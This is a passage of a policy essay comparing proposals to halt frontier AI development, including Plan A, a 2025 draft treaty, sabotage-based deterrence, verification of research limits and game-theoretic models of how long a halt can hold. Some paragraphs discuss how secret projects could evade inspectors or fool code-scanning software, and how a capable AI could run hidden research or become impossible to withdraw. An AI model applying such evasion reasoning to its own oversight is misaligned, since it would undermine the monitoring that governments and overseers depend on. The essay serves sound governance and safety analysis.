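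Plan A would let the United States and China destroy each other's compute. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada. If one side broke the deal, the other could wipe out the advantage the cheater had hoped to gain, but would presumably lose its own compute in return.

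Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries and that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all want something for their cooperation. He also doubts that making both sides vulnerable would make the arrangement stable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) gives two reasons it might not. China could gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy came to depend on them less than America's did, and each side would have to worry about an erratic leader on the other.

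The critique also doubts that China would want the deal. China leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that a roughly eight-month American lead in AI threatens it. One of Plan A's authors replied that this would make China less interested but the United States more so, since whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. That is true, but an agreement requires both countries to want it at the same time.

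The project describes Plan A as a recommendation and as "plausible enough to aim for". Its announcement gives no probability that the two governments will adopt it.

### What people could still do

The two proposals rely on similar inspections but would leave very different amounts of AI work legal.

| Activity | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing models | Allowed | Allowed |
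| Training stronger general models | Banned until the safety conditions are met | Allowed under a rising ceiling, then paused from 2035 to 2040 |
| Research on general AI | Largely banned | Allowed if companies publish it, though regulators can ban risky lines |
| New open-weight models | Only small ones | None from large companies after 2030 |
| Making AI chips | Allowed with tracking, but no work on better designs | Allowed under joint control |
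| Owning a home computer | No change | No change unless production grows a great deal |

Under the 2025 draft, people would keep roughly the AI they have now. Under Plan A, they would get AI that can do most office jobs, an economy that in some years more than doubles, and a payment to every citizen from the proceeds. Companies and voters would accept Plan A more readily, and safety researchers would have much stronger AI to work with. But that AI could also do research for anyone who broke the deal. The 2025 draft avoids this danger by stopping AI development earlier.

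The AI Futures Project takes the stricter option seriously. Its scenario includes a "Plan S" for a much longer shutdown, and one of the authors wrote in a discussion of the project's announcement that this plan "might even be better than Plan A".

### Checking on research

Research leaves far fewer traces than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations behind them needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret team would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

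Scher lists 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers anonymity, money, and asylum for their families. The American financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search suspected sites at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such searches, but none ever has.

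Known AI companies are easier to monitor. Software could scan their code and experiment records for forbidden research and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not see trade secrets unnecessarily. The inspectors would need to be sure that the software scanned everything and that nobody had fooled it. Human auditors could also work inside the companies, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

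One measure would use the monitoring of chips to enforce the limits on research. Anyone who wanted to train a model on a monitored cluster would first submit the code, and inspectors would check it for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still discover a better way to train AI, but using it on a large declared cluster would reveal that the team had broken the rules. The team could still use the method in a secret data centre, which is why Scher thinks such data centres are the hardest problem.

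The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher puts the researchers who matter to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, and guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Scher admits that this estimate is speculative, and it covers only human researchers. A government with a capable model and a hidden data centre could run many copies of the model and employ very few people who might reveal the project. But inspectors can monitor AI systems much more closely than they could decently monitor people.

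The two proposals also differ on secrecy. Plan A would make companies publish their methods so that no one could hide a dangerous breakthrough. In the discussion of the announcement, one reader instead wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they learn. The reader worried that someone might publish a method so efficient that ordinary computers could run a superintelligence. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could use it secretly. Secrecy would keep the method from small groups but would not keep the deal between the two governments stable.

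### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rival states could hold each other back without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposed a theory of deterrence together with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In their theory, if one state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might use covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

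The theory needs neither trust nor inspectors, and large data centres are vulnerable. But under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to respond to an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so it would rest on a guess about the project's purpose and progress. *Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar point about Plan A's threat to destroy compute. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether an advance in AI was dangerous, and they are known for disagreeing.

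A threat to strike a rival's project is either easy to set off by mistake or weak as a deterrent, depending on how much the attacker expects to suffer. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival won and 10 if it launched a strike. It should strike as soon as it thinks the rival's project has more than a 10% chance of winning. At that level of suspicion, up to nine strikes in ten would hit projects that were never going to win. If a strike might start a war, and this raises the loss from striking to 60 units, the state should wait until it is 60% sure. There would be fewer mistaken attacks, but the rival could get much further before anyone stopped it.

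Threatened states would also have a reason to hide or scatter their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. Both written proposals also depend on threats of destruction, but they add declared sites and regular inspections, so both sides would at least have the same facts in a dispute. The 2025 draft also provides a complaints procedure before any attack.

### Relinquishment and the police state

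The debate over what it would take to enforce such limits is older than the present AI industry. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because a bomb takes rare materials and large facilities, while the new technologies would mostly take knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could misuse them. Joy called for "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He accepted that verifying this would take inspections on an unprecedented scale and would strain people's privacy.

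The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied that only a totalitarian government could enforce a broad ban. He argued that a ban would also deprive people of the benefits and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He favoured giving up narrow, especially dangerous applications instead, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

Kurzweil's reply is strong if the dangerous work needs only knowledge and an ordinary computer, as both he and Joy expected. If anyone could build a superintelligence on a laptop, police would have to watch every laptop. But so far, frontier AI has been more like the bomb as Joy described it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.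 The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialized AI chips.

Alexander compares Plan A's rules for chips to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register with the government and submit to inspections, which is a nuisance but has not produced a police state. He thinks the rules would move the chip industry from about average to around the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He also notes that when the Trump administration made AI chipmakers verify their customers and send chips to outside laboratories for testing in January 2026, hardly anyone complained. Alexander is defending a plan he helped write, but a ban that covered only large-scale training would indeed not need totalitarian control.

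Kurzweil's objection is stronger against limits on research. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that governments can limit hardware without violating individual rights, while limits on software and publication would require heavy surveillance of engineers and researchers. Scher's list of measures supports this claim, since it includes lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression. But the measures would target tens of thousands of specialists, far fewer people than Kurzweil had in mind.

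Surveillance could reach everyone else through the AI that stays legal, because Plan A requires that governments be able to check what most AI systems are doing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that people in the story's world would use AI to run companies, design products and plan election campaigns, so officials with access to the AI's workings could see almost everything that matters. The plan promises that some AI services for consumers will keep no records, but it caps compute for the fully private kind at 100,000 H100s, compared with 100 billion for uses without that protection. If the world ever reached both caps, the fully private compute would be about a millionth of the unprotected compute.

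One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open-weight models, and that an unregulated race would produce worse surveillance. The second claim is hard to test. But the critique shows that even a ban limited to large-scale computing can lead to wide surveillance if it lets AI become very capable and then requires policing its use. The 2025 draft is less likely to have this problem, because it stops AI at a lower level of capability and mostly requires checking whether a chip is training a model or running one.

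### Power and secrets

Any halt gives somebody authority over the world's compute. Scher and colleagues argue that going without a halt is worse, because one to ten people at a private company might then control a superintelligence. Plan A tries to spread power by making companies share their methods and giving other countries compute. It predicts that by 2035 this would leave about ten companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

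However, governments could adopt the controls without the safeguards. A commenter on the critique argued that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a nearly identical version that gives it to whoever carries out the plan, and that they would always prefer that version. "Always" is too strong, since voters and courts sometimes stop them. But Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government might ban open-weight models and never get round to making companies publish their methods.

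Inspections would also expose each country's secrets to its main rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this problem largely explains why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promises, but what they see may also help its enemies attack it. If no level of access is both sufficient and safe, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even though one would leave both better off.

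Inspecting a data centre is especially likely to expose secrets, because the same building may hold a company's models, its customers' data and military work. The 2025 draft forbids inspectors to take data away and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. But it also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. This reassures each government that nobody is hiding evidence, but it also shows each of them part of the other's AI industry. Plan A would leave less to steal by making companies publish their methods, but the United States would have to give up much of its lead.

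### Who could end the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. The Executive Council would have to agree on any change to the treaty itself, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by refusing to agree. A country that was behind when the halt began might want it to continue, or might demand major concessions in return for ending it.

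Plan A leaves such decisions to bargaining. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators do not. The two presidents shout and threaten each other on the telephone until both agree to ban it. The critique argues that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and that any voting rule acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. One of Plan A's authors replied that even an unstructured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited readers to suggest a better structure.

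According to Alexander, people make an even bigger decision in 2040. Once they are very certain that AI systems are aligned, they give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other threats to the agreement, while human governments continue to make ordinary policy. The American and Chinese governments may well disagree about whether the evidence is good enough for this. Under the 2025 draft, a disagreement on the council leaves the limits in place. Plan A has no comparable rule, and each side could shut down the other's data centres while they argued.

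## How long a halt could hold

A halt can fail even if no government breaks it or lifts it. Chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to train equally good AI with less compute, so a limit that put superintelligence out of everyone's reach when diplomats signed it may, some years later, leave it within reach of a project small enough to hide. Unlike Vinge's argument from competition, this one applies even if every government wants the halt to last.

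### Matching a frozen frontier

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024, from language models of the years 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months. Suppose the leading developers stop, and a project elsewhere carries on with a fraction *f* of the compute that went into the best existing model. It can match that model once methods have improved by a factor of 1/*f*, which takes

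8 × log₂(1/*f*) months.

A project with a tenth of the compute needs about 27 months, and one with a hundredth needs about 53. Ho and co-authors' 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives 17 to 47 months for the first project and 33 to 93 for the second. Carlsmith uses the same arithmetic to explain why he worries about very long halts.

Because of the logarithm, every tenfold cut in a hidden project's compute adds the same amount of time to a halt. If inspectors reduce the largest hidden project from a tenth of the leader's compute to a hundredth, the halt can hold 27 months longer, and another tenfold cut adds 27 more.

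Cheaper hardware shortens these times for a project limited by money rather than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3× a year. At that rate, a project with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about 42 months instead of 53.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. After another such jump, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need only about four more months of ordinary progress to catch up. Inspectors might have little warning of such a jump.

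### Newer estimates of the rate

Recent estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho now guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a similar central estimate of 9×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the 2025 draft agreement, looked only at how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16× to 60× a year in recent data and predicted about 20× for the following year.

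A low estimate, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is about 1.6× a year when model size and training data stay fixed.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time to match with a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 17.7 months | 59 months | 118 months |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 2.8× | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
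| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI, expected catch-up rate | 20× | 2.8 months | 9 months | 18 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure, for example, leaves out better training data, which seems to account for much of the recent gain. A follower can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. Distillation makes catching up with an existing model much faster than advancing past the best one.

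The data are also poor. MIRI's method gives estimates from 2× to about 30,000× a year, depending on the level of capability. A critic commenting on the post took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, but still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a slower rate of about 3.2× a year, derived from the falling price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

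If a hidden project can learn from models that remain in legal use, the faster catch-up rates apply until it reaches the frontier frozen by the halt. Distillation does not help it go further, because there is no better model to copy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000×, but that advances at the frontier came mainly from more compute. A small project could therefore reach the frontier within a year or two and then slow down sharply, still well short of superintelligence.

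### How a halt and AI research would change the rate

All these rates come from a period when developers used more compute every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5× a year. A halt would end that growth, and some evidence suggests that progress in methods would slow too.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and co-authors estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to do equally well. The improvements they tested together accounted for a gain of less than 10×, and they estimated from published work that the ones they didn't test contributed less than another 10×. That leaves a factor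 of more than 200 unexplained.

Most of the efficiency gain seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, and a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute in the smallest runs and about a twenty-sixth in runs thirty times larger. So developers may have gained more each year from the same few ideas simply because they kept building bigger models.

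If small-scale users gained less than 100× in eleven years, a small project with a hundredth of a rival's compute would have taken more than eleven years to catch up, rather than four and a half. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger than their biggest. Any secret project worth worrying about would train far larger models than these, so it would get much of the larger gain.

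Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most important past algorithmic advances took a large amount of compute to develop and validate. Researchers without big clusters could still have ideas, but they would have trouble telling which ones work at scale.

But AI-run research could shorten the time a halt holds. If it tripled the speed of progress, the 27 and 53 months would shrink to 9 and 18. Ho gives roughly a 15% chance to an extreme case in which automated research makes software 100,000 times as efficient within a year. A project with a hundredth of the compute would then catch up in about five months. Ho expects compute shortages to prevent this, and they would limit a hidden project most, since its AI researchers and their experiments would have to share the same few chips.

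### The room a leader has alone

This arithmetic leaves out the leader's effect on those behind it. When a leader stops, followers lose their supply of new ideas to copy. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around this. The leader's capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The follower advances in two ways:

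monthly progress = own research + δ × (gap to the leader)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month. If both speeds stay constant and the leader halts, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + *u*)/δ months,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind the leader and advances 16.7 points a month, 13.3 through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. At that rate, it is six months behind. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. When the gap is 50 points, diffusion adds half as much as before, and near the end the follower advances by little more than the 3.4 points a month from its own research. Because of this slowdown, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

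Gan set the follower's speeds to fit the AI Futures Project's proposed lag of four to eight months and catch-up time of about a year, so the 12 months is an assumption of the model rather than a result. The model adds the implication that a follower this slow to catch up must get most of its progress from the leader. In Gan's full version, where research accelerates, diffusion from the leader initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

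The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year and stay ahead. It can slow down for longer, but only if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's example, that takes about 0.86% of the leader's compute. If the leader uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, cuts it to 29%. Both figures assume that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower's project remains dangerous until it is also finished, the same pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%.

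Some forms of slowing down can increase risk. Gan tests a rule requiring researchers to use a model that is some months old, which resembles the waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose. Without a foreign rival, the rule lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 68%. With a rival racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader mostly towards the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up.

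### Why an agreement has a clock

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and the halt can last longer than a year. But each has to worry that the other will secretly break the pause. The response window is the time a country has to act after its rival starts cheating and before the breach becomes decisive. Gan treats it as the follower's catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart.

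This window shrinks even if both sides obey the agreement. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, because the chips also serve customers. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has more compute than one that starts on the first day, but only has to catch up to the same models. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, which a comparison of the two countries' best models would not reveal.

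To find out when this breaks the agreement, Gan gives each country four payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a race 1.0, a successful secret breakout 3.2, and waiting while the rival breaks out 0.6. Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, not the more forgiving stag hunt. If monitors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Cheating stops paying when the chance *p* of being caught in time satisfies

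1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32%.

A shorter window requires more monitoring to reach 32%. Each country will give up at most 1.5 for monitoring, because restraint is worth 1.5 more to it than a race.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of restraint after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
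| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The last column falls below 1.0, the value of a race, in month 18.9, when the window drops under 6.9 months. Monitoring could still deter a breach after that, but its burden would exceed the agreement's value to either side.

Deterrence is a low standard here because a 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, even though a country that cheats anyway goes undetected about two times in three. Enough monitoring to catch nine breaches in ten would cost about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what the parties would pay. A race also remains a stable outcome throughout, so the model shows when two willing governments could keep an agreement but does not predict that they would.

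### What the date depends on

The shrinking of the window follows from growing compute. The date follows from numbers that Gan chose, and Gan says so.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
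| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never holds |
| The full-speed run from 0 to 1 takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Matched safety research makes restraint safer, and therefore worth more. In Gan's analysis, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under restraint from 10% to 6.8%, which lets the agreement survive with a window of 5.4 months. With cheap monitoring, by month 31.8 of Gan's example 36-month pause, too little time remains for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the agreement does not break down at that point.

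Compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date most. The assumed growth of 4× a year matches the rise in Anthropic's compute spending that Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Epoch AI also found that overall computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year, and growth at that slower rate would make the date later. Nobody can check the assumed cost of monitoring in a comparable way, because no such system exists. Gan writes that there is also no evidence to guide the values given to survival and to control of the future.

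Another questionable assumption behind the headline figure is that a country wins by passing the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the finish first. The breach is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it to attack.

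The other is the level of danger. The payoffs are based on a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but the race in Gan's simulation carries an 80% risk. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and nothing deters the follower. Six months of safety research make a race safe enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At the low end of Gan's range, where a race carries a 28% risk, restraint has so little benefit that the agreement fails almost immediately. The 18.9-month figure therefore illustrates a mechanism and is not a sound basis for planning a treaty.

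### Five years under Plan A

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. Gan presents the model as a test the plan has to pass, but with the model's basic numbers, the pause falls more than three years short.

Plan A would also make the countries more alike, since it deliberately spreads methods and compute. In Gan's model, a follower with more compute of its own catches up faster. If a 12-month advantage is decisive, the agreement holds for only about a year between exact equals.

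However, Gan's cheat uses its entire research programme, whereas under Plan A nearly all chips sit in audited data centres and only a small remainder could be used in secret. In the model, the speed of a programme's own research rises with the square root of its compute, so a secret programme with 1% of the follower's compute would do its own research at a tenth of the usual speed. In the constant-speed formula, this raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 28, even if diffusion stays as fast as before.

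The punishment also differs, because in Gan's model the honest country can only restart its own research, while Plan A lets each side destroy the other's data centres. If a caught cheat ended up with nothing instead of a race worth 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and the agreement would hold to about month 30, provided the threat was believable. Together with cheaper monitoring, these features might make a pause last five years, but no one has yet run Gan's model with Plan A's terms.

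### Ways to make a halt last longer

Governments could lower the legal limits on the size of a training run, and of an unmonitored group of chips, as methods improve. Carlsmith suggests designing a halt this way from the beginning. Scher and colleagues estimate that, at historical rates, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall by a factor of three each year. Their draft starts at sixteen H100s, so the limit would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, the rules would apply to ordinary computers, and the objections to a surveillance state would grow stronger. Tighter limits can only prolong a halt temporarily unless something also slows improvement in the methods.

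In Gan's model, if limits on chip production stopped the follower's compute from growing, its catch-up time would stop falling, and a halt could be as safe in its fifth year as in its first. The limits would cost chipmakers and their customers a great deal. They also would not stop algorithmic progress, which the model excludes by assuming that both countries stop capabilities research.

A leader can also try to make the follower take longer to catch up. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. Better security at AI companies may therefore delay the follower more than tighter export controls would, though Gan does not estimate what either would cost.

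Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft agreement (and not the Barnett of Mechanize), argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments would probably have to restrict research for a halt to last more than a few months. Scher guessed, speculatively, that a legal ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort, as Gan assumes for research compute, a cut to 10% would stretch the halving time from 8 months to 25. A project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would then need 14 years to match a frozen frontier, instead of four and a half. With a cut to 1%, it would need 44 years.

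These figures assume that human researchers do the work. Barnett warns that restrictions on people would be far less effective once AI can do the research, and that such an AI would be very hard to withdraw. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett considers a loss of control almost impossible to reverse if it comes from better methods or the training of a dangerous model, whereas governments can reduce smuggling if they start early. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, even if they never call a halt.

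### Progress stored up during a halt

The unused chips and methods that would make a breach of Plan A so dangerous are called an overhang. People who oppose a halt often argue that even if it ended on schedule, developers could use the whole overhang at once and make several years of progress in a few months. The Singularity would then come a little later but much more suddenly, with less time to notice mistakes.

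Gan's equations show how large this effect could be if compute keeps doubling every six months. In the table, the halt begins 18 months before AI would otherwise have surpassed human scientists.

| Length of the halt | Time needed after the restart | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
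| 60 months | 1.0 month | 43.0 months |

A two-year halt delays the Singularity by only about a year. After a five-year halt, the most dangerous stretch of development takes a month. The objection is right that development goes faster after a halt, but this does not show that halting is useless, because every halt in the table still delays the Singularity.

A faster restart may also be safer than a slow start today, if researchers have used the time well. In Gan's simulations, which include the stored-up compute, a two-year mutual pause with safety research still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. This again assumes the first country to finish ends the danger. Without that assumption, the chance is 79%, mainly because the follower does less safety research and still has to complete its own run.

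Another reply is that governments can limit how much compute and how many new methods build up during a halt. Capping chip production would prevent extra compute from accumulating, and restricting research would lead to fewer new methods. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that there would be fewer new methods anyway without ever-larger training runs. A strict halt therefore leaves a smaller overhang than a permissive one, but it requires greater sacrifices while it lasts.

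A halt can also end gradually. Carlsmith, who counts overhangs among the real costs of restraint, thinks it misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer a standing system in which developers need approval for each new level of capability, so that the pace of development is limited after the halt too. This answers the overhang objection if the halt ends as planned, but not if it collapses, because then nobody would enforce the limit. A collapse after five years would be worse than one after two, which is why Plan A calls for each side to be able to destroy the chips built since the deal.

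### A few years or several decades

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI "for a few years, and potentially for decently longer". He sees the difficulty of checking research in other countries as a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to halts of several decades. He adds that countries might pull out, for instance after a change of government. But he thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research, since researchers would do the easiest and most useful work first.

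Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and a long halt can always end early. They believe the inspections of chips and research they propose could make a long halt hold, but participation has to be nearly universal. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

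They write that the agreement may not last long enough, and that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the halt themselves.

The two sides disagree more about whether governments can restrict research than about the technology. If research continues at its historical pace, even the slower estimates imply that a project with a hundredth of the compute could match the most advanced AI from the time of the halt in under ten years. If governments suppress nearly all research, and AI does not take over the work in secret, a halt of several decades is at least arithmetically possible.

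A ban with a constant 5% yearly risk of collapse has a 77% chance of lasting five years. If the risk starts at 5% but grows by half each year, because cheating keeps getting easier, the chance falls to 48%, and almost no such ban lasts eight years. For a halt to last decades, inspections and research limits would have to improve about as fast as the technology they restrict.
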